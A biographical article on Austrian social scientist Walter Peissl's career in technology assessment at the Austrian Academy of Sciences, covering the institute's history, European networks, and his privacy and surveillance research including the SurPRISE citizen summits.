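# Walter Peissl: a career in technology assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences

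## Education, consumer protection work and the start in technology assessment, 1985–1990

Walter Peissl (born 1959) is an Austrian social scientist who worked in technology assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna from April 1988 until he retired in 2024. Technology assessment studies the likely social, environmental and economic effects of a technology to advise policymakers and the public. Peissl joined the Academy's Technology Assessment Unit (TAU) in its first months, became its deputy director in 1990, and stayed as it grew into the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), which took that name in 1994. He mainly researched privacy.

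Peissl's career is of interest largely because it overlaps so closely with the history of technology assessment in Austria. Michael Nentwich, the institute's director, called him "a role model of our profession" and the institute's "living institutional memory" in a farewell tribute, *Walter Peissl* (Nentwich, 2024). Nentwich had known Peissl since the early days of the unit, so this is a colleague's praise at a retirement. But the second phrase has a factual basis, since everyone else from the original group except Nentwich had already moved on or retired.

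### What technology assessment does

Austrian technology assessment followed the model of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress set up in 1972 to give its members independent information and advice on scientific and technical questions. The office lasted until 1995, when a new Republican majority cut its budget. By then several European parliaments, including the French, British and German, had similar bodies. Peissl's generation watched the American office at work in the 1980s. In his farewell interview (ITA, 2024), he remembered the reaction in Vienna as "We'll just do it in Austria too!"

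Ernest Braun, who had come to Vienna as a visiting professor from Aston University in Birmingham, did most to bring technology assessment to Austria. Nentwich and Fuchs (2021), in *Three Decades of Institutionalised TA in Austria*, reproduce the definition he gave at a symposium in October 1984, which drew on the original American proposal by Congressman Emilio Daddario. Braun described technology assessment as policy research that gives the policymaker "a balanced appraisal". It identifies the issues that call for a policy, works out the consequences of each available course of action, and presents the findings.

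In 1985, Braun sent the science ministry his plans for an Austrian institute. Either an outside client or the researchers themselves could propose a topic, which the institute's management would then agree on with a scientific advisory board. A team from several disciplines would describe the expected consequences of a technical project, or of a technical solution to a social problem. Where necessary, the team would also include the opinions of interested groups.

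At that point the decision passes from researchers to politicians. A study may recommend a course of action, but a minister or a parliament has to choose, and the choice usually involves questions that no study can settle, such as how much risk a given benefit is worth. Braun insisted on a clear separation between research and politics. Nentwich and Fuchs, who disclose that they both work at the institute, report that its researchers still maintain this separation and that clients have no direct influence on the results of the studies they pay for. They more readily acknowledge that outside funding can steer research towards the questions clients want answered, though it also lets an institute cover more topics and gives some assurance that somebody needs the results.

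In the abstract of a lecture announced by the University of Graz (2020), Peissl describes two tasks for technology assessment. The first is to understand how technology and society depend on each other, and the second is to follow and analyse technical development as it happens and advise politics and society on that basis. His description differs slightly in emphasis from Braun's, which mainly concerns what a technology does to the society that adopts it, because it includes influence in both directions. Peissl's reason for including both goes back to one of his first pieces of work in Vienna.

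### Graz, white-collar workers and consumer protection

Peissl grew up in Graz and completed his diploma at the university there in 1985. He studied sociology and an economic subject, which his biographies name differently. The ITA staff page lists "economics and sociology", while IFZ's *Peissl, Walter*, an older short biography from a research centre in Graz, lists "business management" instead of economics. The two may be translations of the same German term, and neither source gives the degree's formal title. The staff page describes his later doctorate as one in "social and economic sciences", which would fit either subject.

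He finished his doctorate in 1992, four years into his job at the Academy, with a thesis on the sociology of white-collar workers. In 1994 he published a book on the same subject, which the economics library catalogue EconBiz lists as *Das "bessere" Proletariat: Angestellte im 20. Jahrhundert* ("The 'Better' Proletariat: White-Collar Workers in the 20th Century"). Austrian law long treated *Angestellte*, or salaried employees, separately from manual workers. The title still places them within the proletariat, and the quotation marks around "better" suggest some doubt about the value of their higher standing.

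Peissl's thesis did not arise from his paid work, which was in consumer protection until 1988. According to the staff page, he began this work in 1984, a year before his diploma; according to IFZ, he began it after the diploma. Both sources list as his employers the Federal Ministry for Family, Youth and Consumer Protection, where he was an adviser on consumer policy, and the Verein für Konsumenteninformation, the Austrian consumer association, which tests products and advises buyers.

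This work has a clear connection to technology assessment. Consumer advisers and privacy researchers start from much the same person, someone who has to live with a product that somebody else designed and who usually knows less about it than the seller does. In privacy research, that person knows too little about what happens to the data. Peissl drew the connection himself in 2024, when he told the ITA interviewer that his research had "always been about focusing on people", and gave consumer protection, privacy and safety in the workplace as examples. His account holds up reasonably well, although people looking back over a career tend to find a thread in it. As late as 2021, he co-wrote a chapter on biometrics for a yearbook of consumer policy.

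The ministry post had probably taught him something else of use, namely how advice looks from the side of the desk that receives it.

### How the Academy came to have a technology assessment unit

The Academy's first technology assessment group was three years old when Peissl arrived. It grew out of a period when Austrian politicians had good reason to worry about technology. Austrians had voted in 1978 on whether to start up the country's nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and in 1984 protesters occupied the Hainburger Au, a forest on the Danube, to stop a river power station. That year the science minister, Heinz Fischer, also travelled to the United States with the Austrian president. One of Nentwich and Fuchs's interviewees said that Fischer came back fascinated by the OTA and wanted something like it in Vienna.

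Gunther Tichy, an economist who later headed the unit, gave two reasons in a 1997 account why Austria could not realistically copy the American office outright. The government administration in Austria tended to be stronger than parliament, so an office serving parliament alone would have had a weak patron. Tichy also saw in Europe a "fear of contact between science and politics". The founders therefore looked for a research institution to house the unit. They considered the Technical University of Vienna but chose the Academy, which had no part in developing the technologies in question and covered many disciplines. It also already had an institute for socioeconomic research that could take in a new group.

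On 21 June 1985 the Academy attached a working group on technology assessment to that institute and put Braun in charge of it. This gave the politicians a place for technology assessment and spared the Academy's leadership from running another institute. The compromise worked less well for the people who had to share the offices. Peter Fleissner, the deputy director, led a group that did openly committed, critical social research and was used to making decisions together. Braun wanted to keep technology assessment as far as possible from any political cause. The two also differed over how to manage people, and they seem to have disliked each other. The Academy separated them on 11 December 1987 by creating the TAU, with Braun as director and a three-year term from 1 January 1988. It gave the TAU two thirds of the money for technology assessment, which Braun still thought was too little.

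The quarrel was over before Peissl came, but the field still faced the underlying question of how far a researcher can care about the outcome and still count as a neutral adviser. In 2024 Peissl partly sided with Braun, saying that he and his colleagues had "never acted in an activist, but always in a factual manner". He also expressed views that Fleissner might have largely agreed with. He called justice a cornerstone of technology assessment, and he did not consider it unscientific to claim that capitalism promotes inequality, since in his view research had proved it many times.

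Peissl started work on 11 April 1988. In its introduction to his farewell interview, the institute calls him a "founding member of the ITA", which is fair if the founding means the creation of the separate unit in 1988. Braun, the ministry and a handful of Academy members ran the campaign of 1984 and 1985, while Peissl was finishing his diploma and working on consumer policy. Peissl recalls that the unit began as a "group of idealists", six researchers including himself and Braun. According to Nentwich's tribute, Peissl learned the trade from Braun.

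The unit worked in modest conditions, sharing an old flat on Fleischmarkt, in the centre of Vienna, with the institute from which it had just separated. For a while it also rented a second flat across the Danube Canal. Braun hired quickly because he wanted to cover technology in general, not just telecommunications. He added two biologists, another lawyer, a communication scientist, two economists and a sociologist to a team of two physicists and a lawyer who was also a political scientist. Peissl could have counted as either an economist or a sociologist, given his combination of subjects.

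### Telephone exchange or computer network?

The unit nonetheless began with telecommunications. Many firms were filling their offices with computers that had to exchange data, and in 1988 Peissl studied whether they should send it through the telephone system or install a separate network.

The first option was a digital private branch exchange, a firm's own switchboard that connects the extensions in its building with one another and with the public telephone network. Older exchanges passed on speech as a continuously varying electrical signal. A digital exchange turns speech into a stream of bits, so it can also carry computer data. When a computer in one office "calls" a computer in another, the exchange holds a channel open between them until the call ends. This option was attractive because every desk already had a telephone line. A firm could also expect to get, within a short time,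 some of the combined voice and data services that the public network would offer only later. However, it might need extra equipment to send text and data over the existing public lines.

The second option was an Ethernet local area network (LAN), in which computers share a cable separate from the telephone system. A computer splits its data into small packets, adds the recipient's address to each, and waits until the cable is free to send them. If two computers start sending at the same time, both stop and try again after a random pause. A firm that wanted such a network first had to choose its layout, the type of cable, and the rules by which the computers take turns. *Local Network Assessment* (Glen, 1985), a report for the US Department of Commerce, covered these choices and the technical standards that engineers were then writing for them.

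Ethernet was much faster than a digital exchange. A standard channel through an exchange carried 64,000 bits a second, while the usual Ethernet of the time carried ten million, shared among all the machines on the cable. A one-megabyte file, which is eight million bits, would therefore take about two minutes over the exchange and less than a second over an otherwise idle Ethernet. This difference might decide the choice for a firm that moved large files, but it mattered little to one whose staff sent each other short messages, and new cabling throughout a building was expensive. Engineers were also comparing the two options that year. Walke (1988) discussed them in *Digitale Nebenstellenanlagen und lokale Netze* ("Digital Private Branch Exchanges and Local Networks"), a twenty-page article in a German computing journal.

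Peissl found that the choice between sending data through the telephone exchange and building a separate computer network often depended on "who has more power in an organization", though it looked like a technical question of file sizes and cable prices. The department for in-house operations ran the telephone system, and the IT department ran the computers. In 1988 IT was usually the less important of the two because it did not control the telephones. Both departments had a stake in the choice. If the data went through the exchange, operations would control the firm's data traffic as well as its calls. A separate network would presumably have given control of the data traffic to IT.

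Peissl told this story from memory 36 years later and gave no figures, so "often" is his own judgement. He also switched from "I" to "we" while telling it, and said in the same interview that he would always credit results to the team. The unit certainly worked on local networks, which Nentwich and Fuchs list among its first topics.

The lesson, which he called "technology assessment in a nutshell", was that social factors often decide whether and how an organisation introduces a technology. An adviser who compared only speeds and costs could have recommended the better network and not understood why the firm bought the other one. Braun's definition covers the effects of technology on people, but in these firms the relations between people determined which technology was chosen. Peissl described this two-way dependence in his 2020 lecture abstract.

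Peissl gave a second, lighter example in the interview. He said mobile phones kept getting smaller until everybody noticed that the distance from ear to mouth stays the same, and then they grew again. This example is weaker, as he half conceded by going on to mention headsets, which remove that limit, and smartphones, which have become even larger.

For two years the unit worked mainly on telecommunications, studying how the new services would affect employment and what legal problems they raised. In spring 1990 it expanded into genetically engineered drugs, the regulation of genetically modified plants, and renewable raw materials. Peissl became deputy director the same year. The unit's three-year term was due to end that December.

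## Deputy director of the institute and representative in its networks, 1990–2024

For most of 1990, it was unclear what would happen to the unit after December. The Academy allowed such units one three-year extension, but Braun asked it to turn the unit into a permanent institute so that he could keep his staff. He also asked it to stop splitting the money for technology assessment between the unit and the socioeconomic institute from which the unit had separated. The staff, too, argued for an institute in a letter that January.

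The Academy refused to move the money. According to Nentwich and Fuchs, who worked through its archive, it refused because the federal budget had not earmarked the funds for the TAU and because the unit had no monopoly on technology assessment in Austria. Braun became so frustrated with the Academy's procedures that he resigned as director. His resignation made things worse for a while, because the Academy could now consider merging the unit back into the socioeconomic institute. The staff opposed a merger, and so did Braun in one of his last letters. Herbert Paschen, who headed the department of applied systems analysis at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, wrote to the Academy on the unit's behalf.

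The staff had reason to be glad they had resisted when, in early 1991, the state police temporarily closed the socioeconomic institute over an accusation that people there had used its equipment to print communist leaflets. The Academy dismissed employees, but lost in the labour court, apologised and reversed the dismissals.

In October 1990 the Academy granted the TAU a second term, from 1991 to 1993. Braun and Fritz Paschke, the electrical engineer who chaired the unit's advisory board, proposed the Graz economist Gunther Tichy as the next director. Tichy agreed on condition that the Academy turn the unit into an institute, give it enough basic funding and redistribute the technology assessment money. Braun had been asking for more or less the same things. Tichy took office on 11 November 1991, a year after Braun had in practice left.

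Peissl ran the unit as managing director for part of that year, from Braun's final return to England in mid-1991 until Tichy arrived. He was in his early thirties and had been in the profession for three years. As deputy, he had probably been doing some of the job since the previous November, though that is a guess. Nentwich and Fuchs call the whole year an "interregnum" and say that the ministry's support and the staff's efforts prevented a shutdown. By their own dates, however, the danger was greatest before October 1990, when the unit had no assurance of a future. When Peissl took over, it had funding for three years but no director.

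Between autumn 1990 and spring 1991, a core group of eight staff, including Peissl and Nentwich, held a series of retreats on the purpose of technology assessment and the direction of the unit. They decided that the unit should stand between science and policy advice and do both. They also roughly agreed on how far to specialise, how open to be to public participation, how large a typical study should be, where technology assessment belonged among Austria's institutions, and how to handle outside relations.

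Nentwich and Fuchs think these discussions gave the following years a solid intellectual basis. But Fulvio Caccia, a former Swiss member of parliament who evaluated the unit for the Academy in 1993, found that it had no precise identity and that its activities were partly incompatible. He considered this normal in a new institution but likely to cause trouble later. Both judgements could be right, since staff who agree to do two different jobs must still decide how to divide their time between them.

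### Deputy to three directors

Peissl was deputy to Braun for a few months, to Tichy for 14 years and to Nentwich for 18. The directors' work in that time is easier to describe than his. Nentwich calls him a "prudent deputy director" who also brought in new projects and commissions, and says the two achieved a lot because they complemented each other.

Tichy mostly kept the unit's programme but changed its finances considerably. Much of the work depended on outside contracts, and when a contract ended there might be no money to keep whoever had worked on it. Tichy persuaded the Academy's administration to let the unit save some of its outside income, up to about one employee's annual salary. The unit could then keep people on between projects and, for the first time, study topics it had chosen itself. Tichy also wanted more basic research, and the staff began to routinely plan journal articles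 alongside their reports to clients.

Caccia's evaluation was favourable overall, despite his doubts about the unit's identity, and the Academy made the unit a permanent institute on 1 January 1994. Its German name changed too. Braun had chosen *Technikbewertung*, "technology evaluation", because he found the usual German translation of "assessment" inadequate. Tichy preferred *Analyse*, which would have kept the abbreviation TA. The institute instead took the name the staff preferred, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, roughly "estimating the consequences of technology", which sounds less like passing judgement.

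Academy rules obliged Tichy to step down at the end of 2005, the year he turned 67, and the Academy advertised the post internationally. Three people from the institute applied: Peissl, who had been deputy for fifteen years; Michael Latzer, a media economist; and Nentwich, a lawyer who had first worked for the technology assessment group in 1987 and had later moved into research on science and technology. Several experts from Germany and abroad also applied. The Academy chose Nentwich.

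Nentwich and Fuchs do not explain the choice, and it would have been odd for Nentwich to do so. They mention that Nentwich and Latzer each had a habilitation, the qualification beyond the doctorate that German-speaking universities have traditionally expected of professors, but they list only a doctorate for Peissl. An academy of sciences may well have given this difference some weight.

Peissl stayed on as deputy, as Nentwich (2006) told colleagues in the field in *Neuer Direktor des Instituts für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung in Wien* ("New Director of the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna"). Any rivalry between the two men cannot have gone very deep, because they had edited a volume in Tichy's honour together in the year of the competition, and in 2024 Peissl credited Nentwich with the institute's "big leap" towards parliament.

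The institute grew quickly under its new director, from 15 employees in 2006 to 26 in 2008. It grew even though its group for health technology assessment, which studies whether medical treatments work and what they cost, left in 2006 to form its own institute. From 2009 the number of employees settled at around 25. Outside funding paid for almost all of the growth, and the institute's secure funding rose little.

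The Academy itself ran short of money after the financial crisis of 2008, when the government spent less on research. From the middle of that year, it released only a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. It stopped overtime, required approval for any material expense above €1,000, and confiscated its institutes' savings from earlier years, presumably including reserves like the one Tichy had negotiated. The institute's basic budget for 2008 fell by about a tenth, and income from projects covered the loss for a time.

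The institute could survive the cuts, but the Academy also began to consider which institutes it could close or hand over to universities. It wanted to concentrate on basic research and to judge excellence by publications. By that standard, an institute that also advised ministries and informed the public would always look weaker than one that only published. At the end of 2010, the first draft of the Academy's development plan still proposed that the institute leave the Academy. Nentwich lobbied inside and outside the Academy, and the staff produced brochures, a strategy paper and a dossier of "ten good reasons" to keep the institute. Officials at the science ministry were receptive. The draft of February 2011 kept the institute, and that autumn the ministry and the Academy signed an agreement that named political and societal advice as the institute's task. Nentwich and Fuchs describe no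 separate role for Peissl in this campaign.

In its October 2012 self-description in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the institute attributed its survival to strong international networking and to demand for its expertise in the ministries. By then, Peissl had been looking after one of its main networks for nearly twenty years.

### EPTA and the NTA

After helping with a parliamentary enquiry on genetic engineering, the TAU hoped to establish technology assessment for the Austrian parliament, and began by getting to know people who already did this in other countries. In 1992 Peissl attended a United Nations conference that was meant to found a Technology Assessment Network and an International Association of Technology Assessment and Forecasting Institutions. In 1993 he was invited to a meeting of the directors of EPTA, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment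 network. According to Nentwich, he represented the institute in EPTA from then on.

EPTA brings together the bodies that advise parliaments on the effects of new science and technology. They compare findings and methods, hold an annual conference and sometimes carry out joint projects. Peissl's paper *Technology Assessment in Austria*, based on a lecture he gave in Graz in May 2001, dates the network's formal foundation to 1990. A council of members of parliament guides the network, and the directors of the member bodies meet separately. The founding bodies worked in quite different ways. The British office had four scientific staff and wrote short briefing notes, while the Danish Board of Technology was known for involving ordinary citizens.

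Sources disagree on when Austria joined EPTA. EPTA's *Austria* page gives 1992 for associate membership. Nentwich (2014) gives 1993 in a timeline for the institute's twentieth anniversary. Nentwich and Fuchs also give 1993 in one passage, but in another they say the institute took part as an official observer from 1994. These differences are mostly a matter of terminology. EPTA had only members and observers in its early years and introduced the associate category later. Peissl attended a first meeting by invitation in 1993, the institute attended regularly as an observer from 1994, and associate membership is the later name for much the same position. The 1992 date is harder to explain, but it may come from confusion with the founding of the network, which Nentwich and Fuchs date to 1992 rather than 1990.

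EPTA associates could take part in everything except the council. In 2001 Peissl listed Austria among them, along with Belgium, the Czech Republic, Norway, Switzerland and the Council of Europe. The institute's relationship with its national parliament was not close enough for full membership. Size was not the obstacle, since the institute had eleven scientific staff at the time, as many as the largest founding body in his figures.

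The institute opened talks with the parliament's administration in 2012. Barbara Prammer, the president of the National Council, applied for full membership in February 2013, and the EPTA council accepted Austria that September at a meeting in Finland. The other members then asked the institute to take on the presidency as soon as possible, according to EPTA (2016), and it did so for 2016. Peissl had maintained the institute's connection with EPTA for two decades, but he could not have secured full membership himself, because it required the support of politicians.

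In 1994 Peissl co-wrote a comparison of parliamentary technology assessment in Europe. He later cited it in his Graz lecture for the finding that a new body needs eight to ten years before anyone gives it credit for its work. He attributed this partly to the difference between scientists, who want time to be accurate, and politicians, who want an answer almost immediately. Researchers have to learn which questions are relevant and which of those they can answer with their resources.

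The NTA (Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung), which Peissl co-founded in November 2004, is open to anyone in the German-speaking countries with a professional interest in technology assessment, whether or not they advise a parliament. *TA-Institutionen im internationalen Vergleich* ("TA Institutions in International Comparison"), from the Swiss technology assessment body TA-SWISS, counts 40 member institutions and about 250 individual members, whose interests extend to risk research, systems analysis and the study of innovation. The network runs working groups and holds a conference every two years. The Vienna institute hosted the 2008 and 2014 conferences and ran the network's website from 2005 to 2013.

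### The case for working across borders

EPTA's members talked to each other regularly but seldom worked together, and Peissl thought they should do so more often. He and Marianne Barland of the Norwegian Board of Technology made the case in the journal *TATuP* in February 2015. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* defines such work as assessment by a group of institutions from different countries that share an objective but not necessarily a method. It distinguishes this from "pan-European" assessment, which would aim at a collective Europe and smooth over the differences between countries that Peissl and Barland found useful.

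Their evidence was a comparison of ten projects from 2004 to 2011, on subjects ranging from brain science to urban transport. The source of funding made a large difference. EPTA members paid for three of the projects from their own budgets, and at least the more research-like ones suffered. No outside client was waiting for the results, so the work became a lower priority for each institute and took more effort to coordinate. EPTA did better with a simpler format in which each member fills in a common outline on policy in its own country, in time for the annual conference.

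The European Parliament commissioned another three projects, which had a definite reader but also a tight framework. Most of the others were funded through European Commission research programmes, so their topics had to fit the Commission's calls for proposals. Regardless of the funder, texts lost accuracy as they were translated back and forth between English and the national languages, especially when laypeople took part.

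Peissl and Barland still thought the effort worthwhile. Small institutes could learn new methods and use findings they lacked the resources to produce, and many countries have to apply the same European rules anyway. But parliaments had set up these institutes for domestic work, and none had international projects among its formal tasks, so time spent on Europe could look like time taken from the people who paid for it. It was also unclear whom a European study should address. A national institute can write for its parliament and its public, but there was no "European public" that was easy to reach.

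They therefore asked for permanent European funding that did not depend on single projects, and for an organisation to represent technology assessment at the European level. The organisation would lobby for the funding and meanwhile help institutes win money from existing programmes. They left open whether it should be a stronger EPTA or a new association.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. The lack of money and of a client explains why the self-funded projects struggled. But none of the ten projects had the kind of permanent funding the authors wanted, so the comparison cannot show how much difference it would make. They also observe that institutes readily joined projects when European money was available, which suggests that the existing system worked better than their conclusion implies. Both authors also worked for institutes that stood to benefit from such funding. *Doing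 Cross-European Technology Assessment* (Barland, Bütschi and colleagues, 2016), a book chapter Peissl wrote with three others, returned to the subject.

In his farewell interview with the ITA, Peissl said it would be very important to bring Australia into the global network because of its different perspectives on climate change. He also asked whether technology assessment is possible at all in a system that is not democratic, and left the question open. A year later, the institute hosted the first global conference on technology assessment in Vienna, as Nentwich said in the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Climate, AI and genetics* (2025).

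### Retirement and succession

Karen Kastenhofer succeeded Peissl as deputy director on 1 June 2024, according to *We have to see technology as an open question*, the Institute of Technology Assessment's interview with her from later that month. She is a biologist who moved into research on science and technology, and she joined the institute in 2007, during its period of fastest growth. She came to the field through the dispute over genetically modified crops, and told the interviewer she had been surprised that such conflicts are often much less about the technology than about business models and the power of large companies. Peissl had come to a similar view about telephone exchanges in 1988.

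The institute held a farewell for him with speeches, music and cabaret, attended by colleagues from Austria and abroad and members of its scientific advisory board. He had also been something of a house photographer. Nentwich and Fuchs credit him with pictures of Braun at a conference in 1989 and of the institute's successive door signs. The portrait of Kastenhofer that accompanies her interview is also credited to him.

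The Institute of Technology Assessment lists Peissl among its former staff, and EPTA now names Kastenhofer as deputy director. The institute's staff page *Deputy Director*, which gives Peissl as holding the post since 1990, is out of date.

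## Research, publications and teaching

According to Nentwich's farewell tribute, Peissl worked on 77 projects over 36 years, gave almost 200 lectures and accumulated 300 entries in the institute's publications database. The projects covered almost every subject the institute has dealt with, most often information and communication technologies.

The totals mix large and small contributions. Peissl led "many" of the projects, in Nentwich's word, and contributed to the others. The publications that the ITA listed beside his farewell interview include an edited book, handbook chapters, a journal article and a monitoring report for parliament with more than six authors. The totals may also count one text twice, since IFZ's profile from about 2002 lists the same paper as a book chapter and as a working paper in the institute's own series. For these reasons, 300 probably overstates the number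 of separate pieces of research. Rankless, a website that uses the open research database OpenAlex, credits him with only 17 papers and 122 citations. The figure of 17 is probably far too low, because such databases cover journal articles in English better than German reports for a ministry.

### Privacy, from customer cards to counter-terrorism

Nentwich calls privacy Peissl's "life's work" and says that for many years he was the face of the concept in Austria. This work began with a study of customer cards, which can give a shop a record of who bought what and when. Peissl and Nentwich produced *Konsumentenkarten: neue Technologien neue Probleme?* ("Consumer Cards: New Technologies, New Problems?") in 1993, five years after Peissl left consumer protection; EconBiz catalogues it under Nentwich's name. By about 2002, IFZ listed the social effects of chip cards and telecommunications in the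 health sector among Peissl's main interests, along with privacy. All these subjects involve the problem that data collected for one purpose, such as a payment or a treatment, is used by somebody else for another.

In 2001 Peissl, a social scientist, and Tichy, an economist, wrote a chapter on the impairment of privacy in the information society for a volume on fundamental rights from the Österreichische Juristenkommission, an association of Austrian lawyers.

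In his January 2002 working paper *Surveillance and security: a dodgy relationship*, Peissl drew two lessons from the attacks of 11 September. Modern societies are vulnerable, which people had long known, and nobody can foresee such events. The attackers had used "low-tech" means, yet governments around the world were responding by trying to control the electronic world in particular. Peissl reviewed the measures taken in the United States, the EU and some of its member states. He asked whether more surveillance really leads to more security and, if it does, what people will have to give up for it.

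Fifteen years later, *Surveillance, Privacy and Security* (2017) made a much fuller case. Peissl edited the book with Friedewald, Burgess and two others, and the five wrote the introduction together. They accept that more surveillance nearly always means less privacy, but they think it is a mistake to infer from this that giving up privacy must bring security.

One of their reasons is that a system sensitive enough to detect most threats will also flag many innocent people, because real attackers are rare. Suppose the system screens ten million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and that it catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. The police then have roughly a thousand innocent people to investigate for each planner, even though this system is probably more accurate than most real ones.

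The editors also argue that ineffective surveillance uses staff and money that could have gone to addressing the causes of insecurity. They add that the authorities need strong grounds to watch one suspect for a limited time, but can justify watching a whole population by pointing to a general threat, which always exists. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telecommunications companies store everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice later declared it invalid.

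Peissl's claim that nobody can foresee such attacks is open to a serious objection. Two weeks after 11 September, the security expert Bruce Schneier told a London conference that the failure lay in interpreting data, not collecting it, according to The Register's *Broader surveillance won't prevent terrorism* (2001). If Schneier was right, somebody already held usable warning signs, and surveillance might have prevented the attacks if analysts had understood them. Defenders of surveillance can also cite successes, such as the discovery of a suspect planning to attack the New York subway, and many people feel that even one prevented attack justifies the technology. Privacy International's *Surveillance and security* reports this reasoning in order to dispute it and calls the evidence for it shaky at best, as one would expect from a group that campaigns against surveillance.

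The objection weakens Peissl's premise more than his conclusion. Schneier also thought that wider surveillance would not work, and people who cannot interpret the data they have are unlikely to do better with more. A plot uncovered because the police were watching a suspect supports targeted surveillance, which the 2017 editors do not oppose. But nobody outside the security agencies can count the attacks that bulk data helped to stop, so the case against mass surveillance depends more on reasoning about error rates and costs than on measured results.

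### SurPRISE: asking citizens about the trade-off

Politicians who defend surveillance often assume that citizens will accept less privacy in return for more security. SurPRISE, an EU-funded project that ran for three years from February 2012, tested this assumption. The institute coordinated eleven partners, then ten after Spain abolished one of them, Madrid's data protection agency, to save money.

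The project held twelve "citizen summits" in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The organisers chose participants to reflect each country's social and demographic mix. Sally Dibb of Coventry University puts attendance at about 1,800. Another 200 or so people came to smaller meetings in five countries, which explains the figure of about 2,000 in SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report*.

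Participants received a booklet of about 40 pages in advance. At the summit, which took a full day, they watched seven-minute films in which experts with different interests argued about a technology, discussed it in groups of six to eight, and voted anonymously with handsets on about a hundred questions. Each group also wrote recommendations to policymakers. Each country considered two of three technologies:

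- smart CCTV, which adds software to cameras so that they can, for example, recognise faces or unusual behaviour;
- smartphone location tracking;
- deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic on its way through the network.

The results mostly did not support the idea that people trade privacy for security. Participants who felt more threatened were generally no more willing to accept surveillance, although those who worried about their safety online were. Deep packet inspection was the only technology that participants would accept if they considered it intrusive but thought it worked. For the most part, the more intrusive people found a technology, the less effective they thought it was.

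Acceptance depended a good deal on trust in the security agencies and on who was targeted. Participants preferred technologies aimed at specific suspects to those that monitor everyone. Older people were more accepting than younger ones, while income, education and familiarity with the technologies made no significant difference.

Overall, 72% of participants were concerned that surveillance technology was eroding privacy, but the figure was 91% in Spain, 80% in Austria and 38% in Hungary. Feeling unsafe does not explain these differences in any simple way. Only 31% of the Hungarians considered their country safe to live in, which might account for their lower concern about surveillance, but the Spanish figure was also fairly low, at 49%.

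SurPRISE concluded that the trade-off approach is a poor guide for policy. This is reasonable as a finding about public opinion, but a vote cannot establish whether surveillance makes people safer. People who dislike a technology may also call it both intrusive and useless without having thought about the two separately. And the trade-off did appear for one of the three technologies, deep packet inspection, which was the clearest case of mass surveillance and arguably the one where the trade-off matters most.

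The summits also recorded people's views just after they had spent a day on the subject, using material the project had prepared, so these views may differ from those of the general public. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (2025), an article on the format used in the nine countries, describes changes to the original summit format that were meant to produce better scientific evidence while keeping the discussion.

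The project drew 16 policy recommendations from the results, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. They included stronger data protection authorities, less untargeted data collection, and economic and social policies to address the causes of insecurity. They also included technology assessment from the earliest stage of developing a security technology. This last recommendation is sensible, though a project led by a technology assessment institute was likely to make it.

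Peissl's colleague Johann Čas led SurPRISE, as the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Surveillance and Privacy* (2014) confirms in its news of the project's closing conference in Vienna. In 2024, Peissl described the project as work that "we" had contributed to. His documented part is in the 2017 book, which grew out of the conference. SurPRISE held the conference jointly with two other EU projects, PRISMS and PACT, so the book's fourteen chapters draw on more than the citizen summits. Friedewald and colleagues include studies of drones at borders, video surveillance in Greece and airport-style security checks, and a chapter on the trade-off by Stefan Strauß of the Vienna institute.

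Peissl had a smaller part in another European project of the same period. *The Social Perspective* (Webster, Leleux and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how surveillance affects democracy, and Peissl, Čas and Jaro Sterbik-Lamina wrote about changing social values.

Demand for such projects did not last. In his farewell interview, Peissl said privacy research had boomed while the EU was preparing its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Since then, the questions have mostly been about particular systems and software, and technology assessment has been less involved.

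### Back to the consumer: biometrics

Peissl returned to consumer policy in a 2021 yearbook chapter on biometrics, the identification of people by features such as fingerprints or faces. He wrote it with Felix Schaber and Strauß, and its title asks whether biometrics is a convenient key technology for consumers or a surveillance tool.

The smaller SurPRISE meetings show why consumers might need advice on this. Participants regarded biometric identification as reliable, safe and "not intrusive to privacy", but they worried about the databases behind it. Their worry seems better founded than their confidence, because people can replace a leaked password but not their fingerprints. Faces also carry a further risk, since a camera can record them without the person noticing.

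### When to assess a technology, and whom to ask

Technology assessment has no single method. In his Graz lecture of May 2001, Peissl described a procedure from one of the field's earliest textbooks, by Alan Porter (1980). Researchers first define the problem, then describe the technology and the society that will use it, and forecast how both will develop. Next they identify the possible impacts, analyse and evaluate them, work out the political options and communicate the results. Peissl added that researchers should ideally repeat the whole assessment before publishing, assuming that someone will follow at least some of their advice. If a government restricts a technology, for example, the original forecast of its spread no longer holds.

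Early practitioners hoped to cover every aspect of a technology this way. These assessments turned out to be slow and expensive, and they still could not give politicians the certainty they wanted, so institutes moved to narrower studies.

Deciding when to start an assessment is a harder problem. Researchers who assess a technology early know too little about it to give firm advice. If they wait, companies will have already invested large sums and little can still be changed. Peissl's answer was to monitor new technologies internationally and develop a "feeling" for the right moment, though this is hard to teach.

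Peissl discussed technology foresight in a short article, "Technology foresight – more than fashion?", published in the *International Journal of Technology Management* in 2001. Foresight brings people together to think systematically about long-term developments, usually to help a government decide which research to support.

He also had to decide who should take part. In the Graz lecture he described his own institute as one of the more expert-oriented ones, which produced long scientific reports, and predicted that lay people would have a greater role. According to IFZ, he had already written a European study of participatory methods with eleven others, which was then in print. SurPRISE later involved lay people on a large scale, though they judged technologies that already existed.

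Participatory agenda setting brings citizens in earlier, when researchers and funders are still deciding what to study. Peissl wrote about it in 2021 with Niklas Gudowsky, Ulrike Bechtold and Mahshid Sotoudeh, in an article on "democratising utopian thought". The approach avoids part of the timing problem, since people can say what future they want without knowing much about any particular technology. The difficulty comes afterwards, when somebody, usually an expert, has to turn those wishes into research questions.

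### Do clients shape the advice they pay for?

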